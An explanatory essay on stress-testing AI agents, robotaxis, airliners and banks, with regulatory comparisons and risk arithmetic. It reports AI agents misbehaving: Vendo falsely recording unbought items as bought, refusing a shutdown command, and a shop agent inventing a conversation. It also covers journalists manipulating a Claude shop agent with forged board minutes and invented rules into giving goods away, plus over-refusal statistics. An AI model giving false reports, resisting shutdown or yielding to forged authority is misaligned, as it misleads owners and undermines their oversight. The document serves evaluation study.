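On March 31 the agent invented a conversation with a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs, and the next morning it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered this. Testers can hardly write a test for such a failure in advance, which is a good reason to run trials in real shops as well as in simulation.

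For the second phase, Anthropic switched the agent to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. The agent got a customer database and a web browser, and it could now see what it had paid for each item and collect payment before ordering. A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive, and a third designed T-shirts and other merchandise. The business grew to four machines in San Francisco, New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

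One of the most useful changes was a simple procedure that made the shopkeeper agent look up costs and delivery times before it answered a request. Adding a second agent as chief executive helped much less. Discounts then fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and the second agent approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. Anthropic points out that both agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. The second agent is therefore a weak backup, because an argument that fools the shopkeeper will probably fool its supervisor too.

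It is hard to tell how much each change contributed, because Anthropic made many at once. Its employees were also getting tired of pressing for discounts, so the agent faced less pressure as its results improved. Anthropic then let a new group of people attack the agent.

### The newsroom trials

In November 2025, Anthropic installed the shop in the Wall Street Journal's office for three weeks. The newspaper's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) describes how the older version, which started with $1,000, refused to buy a PlayStation while only a handful of staff could talk to it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined. One persuaded it to hold a two-hour giveaway after more than 140 messages. When another cited an invented company rule, it cut all its prices to zero. It bought the PlayStation, gave it away, and ended up more than $1,000 in the red, although the newspaper later returned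 the console.

The newer version, with Sonnet 4.5 and the chief executive, took over after a week. At first it rejected requests for lower prices. Then a journalist produced forged minutes of a board meeting that suspended the chief executive's authority. The shopkeeper recognised the minutes as a likely fraud and warned the chief executive, which demanded confirmation from a real board member. After the two agents discussed it further, the chief executive accepted the minutes anyway, and everything was free again.

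The agent would have passed a test of only whether it could spot a forgery. The newsroom trial ran long enough to show that it could spot one and still give in. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the long message history had made it lose track of its goals. They also noted that this model had fewer safeguards than Anthropic's public models, so a commercial product might have done better.

The second version mostly avoided losses in Anthropic's offices, then failed within two weeks in the newsroom. The journalists were probably more difficult customers, but nobody can rerun the trial with the same people and a different model to measure the difference.

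*Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a later trial in which about 25 journalists at Fortune asked an Andon Labs agent, Vendo, to buy supplies for a conference. Vendo rejected a forged letter, written on hotel notepaper, that named senior staff. This is encouraging, but one forged letter is a much milder test than 140 messages.

When dozens of requests arrived at once, Vendo lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when it hadn't bought them, and ordered everything the night before the conference. The supplies arrived just in time. The false records are more worrying than the delay, because a manager who checked them would have believed the items had been bought.

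One journalist also told Vendo to shut itself down and hand control to a person, and it refused. The refusal may have been correct, because a customer shouldn't be able to close the shop. A complete test would have the owner give the same command and check that the agent obeys.

Andon Labs has since moved on to a shop and a café, which hire people for the physical work. Its chief executive, Lukas Petersson, says he doubts humans could run the vending machine much better, and that simpler businesses suit the agents best. He has a stake in these claims, so published accounts for each shop would be better evidence.

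### ARIA, a programme with three levels

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a programme called ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), which puts the same application through three kinds of test. According to NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024), model testing confirms the capabilities a developer claims, red teaming stress-tests the application, and field testing examines how people use it normally.

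*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot to which five organisations submitted seven applications. The applications did three harmless tasks that stood in for more serious ones.

| Task | What counts as a failure | What it stands in for |
|---|---|---|
| Discuss a television series | Giving away the plot | Leaking private or dangerous information |
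| Plan a meal | Including a forbidden ingredient | Ignoring what a particular user needs |
| Plan a trip | Inventing a place or route | Stating falsehoods with confidence |

Withholding permitted information also counts as a failure, so an application that refuses every question can't pass. In τ-bench, by contrast, the agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks.

Some of the fixed prompts are deliberately awkward. The meal planner has to suggest hamburgers for someone with coeliac disease, and then a user asks why the recipe contains no cheese. The red team has instructions to break the application's rules any way it can, for example by getting it to recommend driving from San Diego to Honolulu. Field testers use their own diets and travel plans, and keep chatting until they have what they need.

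NIST (2025) combines experts' judgements of the conversations with the testers' own ratings into a risk score from 0 to 10, where higher scores are worse.

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, trips | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| B, television | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| C, meals | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

In all three examples, the overall score equals the highest of the three level scores, so a good result at one level can't offset a bad one at another. Averaging would have hidden the problem with application C, whose mean is 4.16.

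Each application did worst at a different level. If NIST had skipped the fixed prompts, C's score would have fallen from 6.30 to 3.39. Without field testing, B would have scored 3.55 instead of 4.29. This is a good reason to use several kinds of test, although three examples can't show how often results differ between levels. NIST also warns against ranking the applications, because each did a different task.

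Application B's field testers hardly complained of spoilers, but they rated its answers as rather unhelpful, incomplete and unsatisfying, which pushed its field score above its red-team score. It may have avoided spoilers by telling people too little, a failure that a red team looking for spoilers could easily miss.

The scores depend on human judgement, which was often uncertain. In one set of annotations, the experts marked 185 rule violations and 445 cases without one, and could not decide on 111. In a smaller set that NIST calls calibrated, they marked 49 violations and 218 cases without one. Violations made up 29% of the decided cases in the first set and 18% in the second, so the choice of annotations could change a developer's result considerably.

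ARIA has no pass mark, and GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* notes that it isn't a certification programme. NIST published the example scores without naming the products. This probably makes developers more willing to take part, but buyers can't use the results. In September 2026, NIST released a planning manual that sets out the components of an ARIA-style evaluation, so other organisations can now run one.

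### A robotaxi and an airliner

Waymo tests its cars in simulation, on closed tracks and on public roads, and has published papers on how it decides that new software is ready. One method compares the software with a computer model of a sober driver who never looks away from the danger. In a comparison Waymo reported in 2022, the model driver avoided 62.5% of reconstructed fatal crashes and Waymo's software avoided 75%.

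That is a demanding standard, since real drivers are sometimes tired or distracted. But it tests one car at a time, so it could not have revealed that a blackout would overwhelm the remote staff. In November 2025, a month before the staff fell behind in San Francisco, Waymo announced that independent auditors had reviewed its remote assistance. Such an audit checks procedures and training, and auditors can complete it without simulating a surge in requests.

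Aviation rules are much more specific about power. In the United States, the maker of a large airliner must show by analysis, tests or both that the aircraft can fly safely for at least five minutes without normal electrical power, starting from its maximum altitude in clear weather. The Boeing 787 depends on electricity more than most airliners, and even its brakes are electric. If its generators fail, it can draw power from batteries and a small turbine that drops into the airstream.

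The backups were needed in a real failure before the aircraft entered service. On November 9, 2010, a fire in an electrical panel cut primary power on a 787 during a test flight as it approached Laredo, Texas. The turbine deployed and the crew landed safely. Boeing stopped test flights for about six weeks and changed the panels and the power management software.

In 2015, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reported another defect, which Boeing had found in a laboratory test. If a 787 stayed switched on for 248 days, a software counter would overflow and all the generator control units could shut down at once. A common type of counter fills up in about that time when it counts hundredths of a second. Extra generators gave no protection, because their control units ran the same software and would reach the limit together. A five-minute test could not have found this fault. The FAA ordered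 airlines to switch the power off at regular intervals until Boeing had a permanent fix.

### Comparing the four programmes

A blank cell means that the published accounts discussed here describe no such test. The developer may still have done one.

| | Power or network loss | Malicious people | Messy input | Real-world trial | Independent tester | Failures published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
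| Project Vend | | Yes, staff and journalists | Yes, from real customers | Yes | Partly, through the newsrooms | Yes, in detail |
| ARIA pilot | | Yes, red team | Yes | Partly, real users in a test environment | Yes, NIST | Yes, without product names |
| Waymo | Partly, in real outages | | Yes, on public roads | Yes | Partly, outside audits | Crashes, but not routine stoppage data |
| Boeing 787 | Yes | | | Yes, flight tests | Partly, the FAA delegates some checks to Boeing staff | Yes, defects that need a mandatory fix |

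The two programmes for language models test thoroughly how agents deal with people, but they don't test loss of power. An agent in a shop also depends on a payment system and a network, so Andon Labs could easily fill that gap by cutting the connection on a busy afternoon while somebody presents a forged invoice. An agent that can handle each problem separately might fail when they happen together, because it can't check the invoice while its records are unavailable.

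The 787 has the clearest test for loss of power, partly because the law requires one. The people in charge of the other programmes mostly chose what to test.

### Testing, passing and publishing

Laws can require a company to test its system, to pass the test, and to publish the result, and a company can meet one of these duties without meeting the others. Suppose a robotaxi company simulates a citywide blackout and finds that its cars would delay an ambulance by 40 minutes. Running the simulation satisfies the duty to test. To satisfy the duty to pass, the company must keep the delay below some limit, such as two minutes, before its cars may carry passengers. The duty to publish lets the fire department see the result and plan for it.

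A rule that only requires companies to test has little force, because a company can choose an easy scenario. If the rule requires them to pass, someone has to set the limit and the test conditions. Requiring companies to publish their results may discourage difficult voluntary tests, since a company that looks hard for failures will have more to report.

| Rule or standard | Duty to test | Duty to pass | Duty to publish results |
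|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, but the provider sets the thresholds | To customers, in the instructions |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Yes | No fixed limit | No |
| UN Regulation No. 157, automated lane keeping | Yes | Yes | No |
| UL 4600, autonomous products | Yes, for companies that adopt it | An assessor judges the safety case | No |
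| California's passenger safety plans | No | No, but the plan has to be complete | No |
| US bank stress tests | Yes | A worse result means holding more capital | Yes |

### What EU law requires of AI developers

The EU AI Act classes systems as high-risk if they perform certain sensitive tasks, such as screening job applicants or assessing credit. Article 15 requires these systems to withstand errors and faults, including those that arise when people or other systems interact with them. They must also resist attackers who tamper with their training data or craft inputs to mislead them.

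Providers have to test against metrics and thresholds that they define beforehand. This stops them from picking a flattering measure afterwards, but they still choose the thresholds. For most high-risk uses, providers also check their own compliance. The customer receives instructions stating how robust the system was in testing and which foreseeable circumstances could make it less robust. The Act doesn't specify a scenario such as the loss of a data centre during an attack, although technical standards could add one.

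These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law has moved them to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts. The delay gives standards bodies time to finish the technical details, but for now customers have to ask for robustness evidence in their contracts.

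The Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing, which includes red teaming, and to reduce any very large-scale risks they find. It presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. A developer that tests badly can break the law, but the Act sets no rate of successful attacks at which a model is barred from the market. Developers give their documentation to the European Commission's AI Office, not to the public. A voluntary code of practice adds outside evaluators in many cases and published summaries in some.

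Most of the Act's duties don't apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own approval rules.

### Rules and standards for automated vehicles

UN Regulation No. 157 has a real pass mark. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane while a driver stays ready to take over. One requirement concerns another car that cuts in front at a lower speed. The system has to avoid a collision if the time to collision, at the moment the other car enters the lane, is longer than

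v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. If the car brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the gap shrinks by v² / (2 × 6) metres before the two speeds match. Dividing that distance by v gives the first term, and 0.35 seconds allows for the system's delay. If the difference is 10 metres per second, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of about 12 metres. The other car also has to be visibly moving sideways for a short time beforehand.

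Because this worst case has stated conditions, any two manufacturers can compare their systems on it. The approval authority has to simulate a failure in at least one unit of the system, but the regulation excludes testing several failures at once. This is a weakness, because the test doesn't cover a flood or power cut that disables two units together.

A broader UN draft covers vehicles that drive themselves without anyone ready to take over. A UN working party approved it in January 2026 and sent it forward for a vote in June. The draft relies less on fixed manoeuvres and more on an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, a safety case, track and road tests, and reports from vehicles in service. These reports matter most for fleet-wide failures, because a test of one car can't show what happens when a thousand need help at once.

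UL 4600, first published in 2020, is a voluntary standard built around the safety case. To make one, a company starts with a claim, such as "a blackout will not make our cars block emergency vehicles". It then breaks the claim into smaller ones: the cars recognise dark signals, staff answer within ten seconds, and a car that gets no answer can leave the lane. Each smaller claim needs evidence, and an independent assessor looks for gaps.

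The standard lists hazards that the company must consider or explain why they don't apply, but it doesn't specify a number of test miles or a maximum crash rate. It also calls for indicators that warn when an assumption stops being true. For example, if a safety case assumed answers within ten seconds, longer waits would show that the case no longer held and give managers a reason to suspend the service early. The approach depends heavily on the assessor, because a persuasive safety case can still rest on a test with too few cars.

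### California's approval of Waymo

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether driverless cars may use public roads, and the state's utilities commission reviews how the companies operating them protect their passengers.

The DMV approved Waymo's larger service area on November 21, 2025, a month before the blackout. The California Public Utilities Commission reviewed the expansion after the blackout. On May 1, 2026, its staff asked Waymo how it would protect riders during operational disruptions. Two weeks later, Waymo described its incident response teams, its measures for limiting disruption and its messages to riders. The commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) found that the reply answered the question and that the safety plan was complete. It approved the expansion on August 14, effective the same day.

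The approval doesn't mention a test of these procedures or limit how long a car may block a street. San Diego's public transport agency had warned that Waymo's cars could stop on its tram tracks, and cited the San Francisco blackout. The commission's staff ruled this outside the scope of the review, because the DMV handles road safety and wider policy belongs in a separate rulemaking. The staff may have read their powers correctly, but they left the cars' effect on the road to the DMV, which had approved the cars before the blackout.

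Other California rules that took effect in 2026 do set measurable limits. Since July 1, emergency officials have been able to send a company an electronic order to keep its cars out of an area, and the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to comply. Companies also need a dedicated emergency phone line, and the DMV's new regulations require them to answer emergency responders within 30 seconds. During the December blackout, San Francisco's dispatchers had struggled to reach Waymo.

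These duties don't require practice, so a company that never practises them can still comply until it fails to perform one. The two-minute limit applies only to the company's instruction to its cars, and a car stuck in traffic may take much longer to leave. The city could run an unannounced annual drill with a simulated earthquake to test whether the company can perform its duties and how long its cars take to leave.

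### Bank stress tests as a model

Bank supervisors have a method for setting such a scenario. Each year the US Federal Reserve publishes a hypothetical recession and applies it to every large bank. In the 2025 version, unemployment rose to 10%, house prices fell by 33% and commercial property prices fell by 30%. The Federal Reserve uses its own models to estimate each bank's losses from data the bank supplies, and publishes the results by name. A bank whose capital would fall from 12% to 8% of its risk-weighted assets has to hold roughly those four points on top of the 4.5% minimum, or 8.5%, before counting dividends and other requirements. A worse result raises the amount of capital the bank must hold, which costs it money even if it stays above the minimum.

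A common scenario would make robotaxi companies' worst cases comparable. A regulator could specify that power fails in a third of the city, mobile networks run at half capacity, and 30% of the fleet asks for help within ten minutes. Every company would report how long its cars blocked traffic. The regulator would need its own simulator, or at least the right to inspect each company's, because a company can make the scenario easy by assuming that its staff answer quickly.

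The scenario also has to include the right danger. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 after rising interest rates reduced the value of its bonds. The bank was not yet part of the Federal Reserve's test, but the test might not have helped, because the main scenarios of 2022 and 2023 assumed that rates would fall. Supervisors can reduce this problem by using several scenarios and changing them every year, which also makes it harder for banks to prepare for only one scenario.

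In January 2026, the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority run AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for a market shock that AI causes or worsens. The committee can't compel either body to do so, and a published scenario with results would show that they had acted. UK banks must already keep disruption to important services, such as payments, within set limits in severe but plausible scenarios. A bank that relies on one AI supplier to detect fraud should therefore test what happens when that supplier fails. Testing each bank separately would still miss the combined effect of twenty banks losing the same supplier at once.

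## When is average performance the better target?

If a regulator made robotaxi companies rehearse an earthquake before entering a new city, the companies would probably expand more slowly. If their cars also crash less often than human drivers do, some people would be injured because of the delay. In some cases, then, a developer does more good by improving average performance than by testing for the worst case.

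### Common failures and the cost of delay

An average weights each kind of failure by how often it happens and how much harm it does. Suppose an airline's agent gets the date wrong in 1% of bookings, and each mistake costs $20 to fix. Once in a million bookings, it also deletes a company's travel records, which costs $100,000. Over a million bookings, the wrong dates cost $200,000 and the deletion costs $100,000. A team with time to fix only one of these problems should fix the dates, even though a single deletion does far more harm than a single wrong date.

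Developers also learn from ordinary use. After a crash on a public street, Waymo discovered that its cars could lose track of a traffic officer's command when the officer was hidden from view. Nobody had written a test for whether an AI agent running a shop would promise to deliver goods while wearing a blue blazer. A developer that waits until its tests cover everything may never release its system.

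Delaying deployment can also harm people. Waymo now drives more than 4 million miles a week, and it estimates that its cars prevent one crash with a serious or fatal injury every eight days, compared with human drivers over the same distance. By that estimate, a six-month pause would lead to about 23 more such crashes.

That figure assumes people would otherwise drive the same number of miles, but a robotaxi also drives empty between passengers. If it drives two miles for every private-car mile it replaces, a crash rate that is 82% lower per mile is only 64% lower per trip. The ride may add risk for a passenger who would otherwise take the train.

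### RAND's estimate of the lives at stake

The best-known version of this argument is *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. They compared allowing driverless cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

Their model adds up road deaths year by year. In simplified form,

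deaths in a year = V × [(1 − a) × h + a × r],

where V is the total distance driven, a is the share of it that driverless cars drive, and h and r are the death rates per mile for human drivers and driverless cars. All four can change over time. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, stress that the model does not predict how quickly the cars will spread or improve. Users supply those assumptions, and the model works out the deaths.

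RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out two of the 500 scenarios they examined.

| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% better than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Cars become nearly perfect | 2035 | By 2040 |
| Driverless cars reach 80% of miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved in the US by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

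Very few of the extra 520,000 lives saved come from the 10% safety advantage itself. About 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016. If driverless cars had driven a tenth of the miles, they would have saved about 370 lives by being 10% safer, or about 3,330 by being 90% safer. Early introduction saves more lives in the model mainly because the fleet is already large when the cars become very safe.

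The result therefore depends on how much longer the cars take to improve without wide public use. If developers could reach the same standard by 2025 through simulation and supervised driving, waiting until then would cause far fewer extra deaths than a 20-year delay.

According to the passage quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*, early introduction saved more lives in the long run under every set of conditions the researchers tried, and in the short run under nearly all of them. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all the scenarios share the same model, and its listed inputs don't include a public backlash. Kalra acknowledged that a backlash after one crash could halt the industry and cause the greatest loss of life over time. She thought the right threshold was probably between slightly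 better than average and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that her husband was president of Nuro, a driverless vehicle company, when the report came out, and said that he had no influence on the work.

A threshold of "safer than average" can also weaken the incentive to improve further. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warned that makers might build cars only as safe as the rule requires. That would undermine the model's assumption that the cars keep improving.

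### How often robotaxis crash

Driverless cars spread as taxis, a few cities at a time, rather than going on sale in 2020. Researchers can now measure how often at least one company's cars crash.

The newest independent study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund. It compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with about 222 billion miles driven by humans. The comparison covered the same urban areas in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin for both groups and excluded freeways.

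Robotaxi companies had to report almost any contact, while people often don't report a scraped bumper. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 reported crashes, or 7.4 per million miles, which looks worse than the human rate of 4.06. Teoh and colleagues therefore read each account and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They answered yes for 25 of the crashes and maybe for 39. Together, these came to 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than human drivers had. They used this figure rather than the 88% reduction they would have found by counting only the clear cases.

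Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure is based on two crashes. Waymo and human drivers also spread their miles differently among the four cities, which could distort the total. Weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's mileage there barely changes the total, giving a reduction of about 67%.

Waymo publishes its own comparison, with more miles and a different human benchmark.

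| | IIHS | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | About 50 million, 2021–2024 | 271.3 million, to June 2026 |
| Human comparison group | Police-reported crashes in the same urban areas | Police-reported crashes, weighted toward the streets where Waymo drives most, plus an allowance for unreported injuries |
| Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Injury crashes per million miles, humans | 1.49 | 3.77 |
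| Reduction | 81% | 82% |

The reductions agree closely, but the rates behind them don't, because Waymo counts minor injuries that the IIHS left out and estimates a much higher rate for human drivers. Even a deliberately harsh comparison, using Waymo's count of its own crashes and the IIHS's rate for human drivers, puts Waymo 55% lower. The claim that Waymo's rate is lower is therefore well supported, but how much lower depends on the benchmark.

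Waymo reports a 95% reduction in crashes with serious or fatal injuries. Its figures imply about three such crashes where human drivers would have had 58. With so few crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 99%.

RAND's model counts deaths, and neither source shows whether self-driving cars cause fewer of them than human drivers do. At the human rate in the IIHS data, 50 million miles would produce about 1.1 fatal crashes, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would have about a one-in-three chance of having none. Waymo also says it has not driven enough miles to compare deaths.

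The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers (Goodall, 2021, *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles*), so a car that beats it isn't necessarily as safe as a careful driver. The average also includes old cars without automatic braking. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), an insurance study covering 25.3 million Waymo miles found injury claims 92% lower than for all human drivers and 90% lower than for people driving recent models. Newer equipment therefore explains little of the gap.

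These results don't carry over to other companies. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that reports driverless crashes to the US regulator, but it doesn't use mileage, so it can compare only the mix of crash types. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested the open-source driving system Autoware.Universe in simulation and on a track in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026). It crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the average human rate. The case for early deployment depends on a particular system's measured record, so it doesn't support letting Autoware carry passengers.

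### What caution costs

A car can avoid many collisions by stopping whenever it is unsure, but the driver behind may not expect it to stop. Nearly half of the injury crashes in Waymo's data were rear-end collisions. Waymo had 48% fewer of these than the human benchmark, compared with 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections. In two-vehicle crashes in the IIHS study, another vehicle rear-ended a Waymo 13 times, and a Waymo rear-ended another vehicle twice. The data don't show how many of the 13 followed an unnecessary stop. During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's cars also blocked traffic and emergency vehicles because they were too cautious.

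Protection against rare failures can cause more harm than it prevents if it makes a safer service too expensive. For example, a set of trips might cause 100 injuries with human drivers and 18 with robotaxis. A backup sensor might prevent 2% of the robotaxi injuries but raise fares enough to send a tenth of the passengers back to their own cars. The robotaxis would then cause about 16 injuries and the returning drivers 10, so the total would rise from 18 to 26. If the company can absorb the cost without raising fares, the sensor is worth having.

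Language models can be too cautious and refuse harmless requests. In 2025 Anthropic described *Constitutional Classifiers*, a safeguard that checks conversations for help with weapons such as dangerous chemicals. In an automated test, it cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4%. It also raised refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing power needed by 23.7%. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that a newer version refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic and needs far less computing power.

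That rate is low, but on a service with 100 million requests a day it would mean 50,000 refusals. Some of them may be justified, so this safeguard's rate of mistaken refusals may be lower. The figure excludes refusals by the model itself, and Anthropic measured its own product. Still, the change between versions shows that developers can reduce over-refusal without simply giving up protection.

Image recognition provides an older example of the same tension. Ordinary training minimises the average loss L over images x with labels y. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss that an attacker can cause:

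minimise E[ max L(x + δ, y) ], where the maximum is over all small changes δ.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018), Madry, Makelov and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The attacker could change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, a difference people can hardly see.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
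|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 3.5% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |

The robust model lost 7.9 points of ordinary accuracy. Based on these figures, its average accuracy is higher than the ordinary model's only if an attacker supplies more than about 16% of the images. A photo album should therefore use the ordinary model, but a system that checks identity documents might need the robust one, because a forger chooses its input.

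Researchers then disagreed about whether the loss in accuracy was unavoidable. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that it is unavoidable in a simple mathematical setting. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues found that images of different categories in common datasets are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust in principle. Later models came closer to being both. By 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues had used more computing power and artificial training images to reach about 94% accuracy on unaltered images and 74% under a stronger set of attacks. The best ordinary models score above 99% on unaltered images, so some loss remains, though it is smaller than before.

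### What an average can hide

Koopman, who proposed earthquake tests after the San Francisco blackout, is also one of the main critics of judging driverless cars by total deaths. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) agree that these cars should cause less harm overall than human drivers, but argue that this isn't enough. In one of their hypothetical cases, road deaths fall by half, but everyone harmed is a child getting on or off a school bus. Few people would call that technology acceptable.

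Current data don't show such a shift for Waymo. In the IIHS study, its rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than that of human drivers, but this estimate is based on only three crashes, and the true rate could be anywhere from 62% lower to nearly four times as high. Waymo's larger dataset has nine injury crashes with cyclists, compared with the 65 expected from the benchmark. This is reassuring for cyclists as a group, but smaller groups, such as wheelchair users, could still face a higher risk, because the published figures don't count them separately.

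Correlated failures are a more serious problem with using average performance as the target. Koopman and Widen warned in 2024 that a power outage, an overloaded mobile network or a faulty software update could affect hundreds of cars at once. The San Francisco blackout did this a year later and caused long delays, but a faulty update could be much worse. In a fleet of 4,000 cars, an update that made one car in 100 crash badly before engineers withdrew it would cause 40 serious crashes. Waymo's cars have avoided about 55 serious crashes in all their driving so far. A good record over millions of miles gives little information about how likely such an event is if it hasn't happened yet.

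In a statement about the IIHS study, reported by Smart Cities Dive, Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, said that people should judge these cars by data over millions of miles, not by one viral video or isolated incident. That is sound advice about ordinary collisions, but one incident may be the only warning of a defect that every car in the fleet shares.

Some losses also can't be reversed. An airline can refund a thousand wrong bookings and keep operating, but a bankrupt firm can't recover with next year's savings, and preventing any number of scratches won't bring back someone who has died.

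### Two systems and a rare loss

The difference matters, for example, if system A loses 1 unit every day and system B loses 0.5 a day but also has a 1% chance each year of losing 10,000.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday losses in a year | 365 | 182.5 |
| Expected rare loss in a year | 0 | 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 |
| Expected total | 365 | 282.5 |
| Total in a bad year | 365 | 10,182.5 |

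On average, B costs 82.5 units a year less than A, and in 99 years out of 100 it costs half as much. But A has a much lower conditional value at risk for the worst 1% of years. Both measures are correct, so the choice depends on whether the owner can bear a loss of 10,000.

A large company with 1 million in reserve can absorb the loss and should choose B. A small one with 5,000 would go bankrupt, and the chance of that happening over ten years is about 10%. It could still choose B if it can buy insurance. With a premium of 150, B costs a fixed 332.5 a year, which is less than A costs, and the premium exceeds the insurer's expected loss of 100.

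If 100 firms run B and fail independently, the insurer expects about one claim a year. If they all run the same software and fail together, the insurer owes 1 million units in a single year, or 100 years of expected losses. The average annual loss is the same in both cases, but an insurer with ordinary reserves survives only the first.

The choice also depends on the 1% estimate. B has the lower average only while the yearly chance of the large loss is below 1.825%. At 2%, B would cost 382.5 a year and be worse on both measures. By the rule of three, an owner would need about 160 years of operation without a large loss, or 160 independent copies running for one year without one, to show that the chance is below the break-even point. After watching B work perfectly for five years, an owner would still know very little about that chance.

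### Limits on severe harm

A developer doesn't have to choose between the average and the worst case. It can minimise the average loss while keeping the risk of severe harm below a limit:

minimise E[L], subject to P(L > ℓ) ≤ ε.

Here L is the loss in a year, ℓ is the threshold for a severe loss, and ε is the highest acceptable probability of exceeding that threshold. Suppose the small company allows a 0.5% yearly chance of losing more than 5,000. B exceeds this limit. If a safeguard that costs 60 a year halves the chance of the large loss, B's expected cost becomes 182.5 + 60 + 50 = 292.5. B then meets the limit and is still cheaper than A.

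Aviation already works roughly like this. US rules for large airliners require that any failure condition that would prevent safe flight and landing be extremely improbable and not result from a single failure. FAA guidance defines "extremely improbable" as about one in a billion per flight hour. Within those limits, manufacturers compete on fuel efficiency, price and comfort.

A fixed limit can also lead to poor decisions. The rule might require a fix at any cost when the chance of the large loss is 0.51%, but no improvement at all when it is 0.49%. One remedy is to require further improvements below the limit whenever their cost is reasonable. Koopman and Widen propose a broader set of conditions: a car should be safer than human drivers overall, not shift risk onto vulnerable people, not drive negligently, and follow industry safety standards.

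Another approach is to demand more robustness as a system gets more freedom to act and can do more damage. Suppose a firm accepts an expected loss of one cent per task from an agent's incorrect payouts.

| Largest payment the agent can make | Highest acceptable failure rate | Clean trials needed to show it |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 1 in 5,000 | 15,000 |
| $5,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1.5 million |
| $500,000 | 1 in 50 million | 150 million |

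The firm can realistically test the $50 agent. For the largest payments, requiring a person's approval is far cheaper than running 150 million trials. The firm can then let the agent handle small refunds and learn from the agent's mistakes, which keeps much of the benefit of early use. A robotaxi company can likewise enter a new city with 50 cars before it sends 1,000, and install each software update on a few cars first.

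### Disagreements about facts and values

Better evidence could settle some of the disagreement. RAND's argument depends on how much faster cars improve when the public uses them, and on whether a bad crash would set the industry back for years. The counterargument depends on how likely one fault is to disable or crash a whole fleet. Companies could help answer these questions by publishing their mileage, their stoppages and the effects of each software update. Researchers can calculate Waymo's crash rate because the company chooses to publish its mileage, but no US rule requires its competitors to do the same.

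Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same figures. Goodall, quoted by Koopman and Widen, gives the example of a car that kills 1,000 fewer occupants but 100 more pedestrians. Someone who cares only about the total would allow it because it saves a net 900 lives. Someone else may object that the pedestrians bear a new risk for the benefit of people who chose to ride in the car.

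People also disagree about whether to expose today's road users to extra risk so that cars become safer for later ones, and about whether 100 deaths in one disaster are worse than 100 deaths spread over a year. A disaster can overwhelm hospitals and leave a town without its doctors or teachers, which is a factual reason to treat it as worse. Someone who would still pay more to prevent the disaster after counting those effects is making a value judgement, which crash statistics can't disprove.

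## What does passing a stress test prove?

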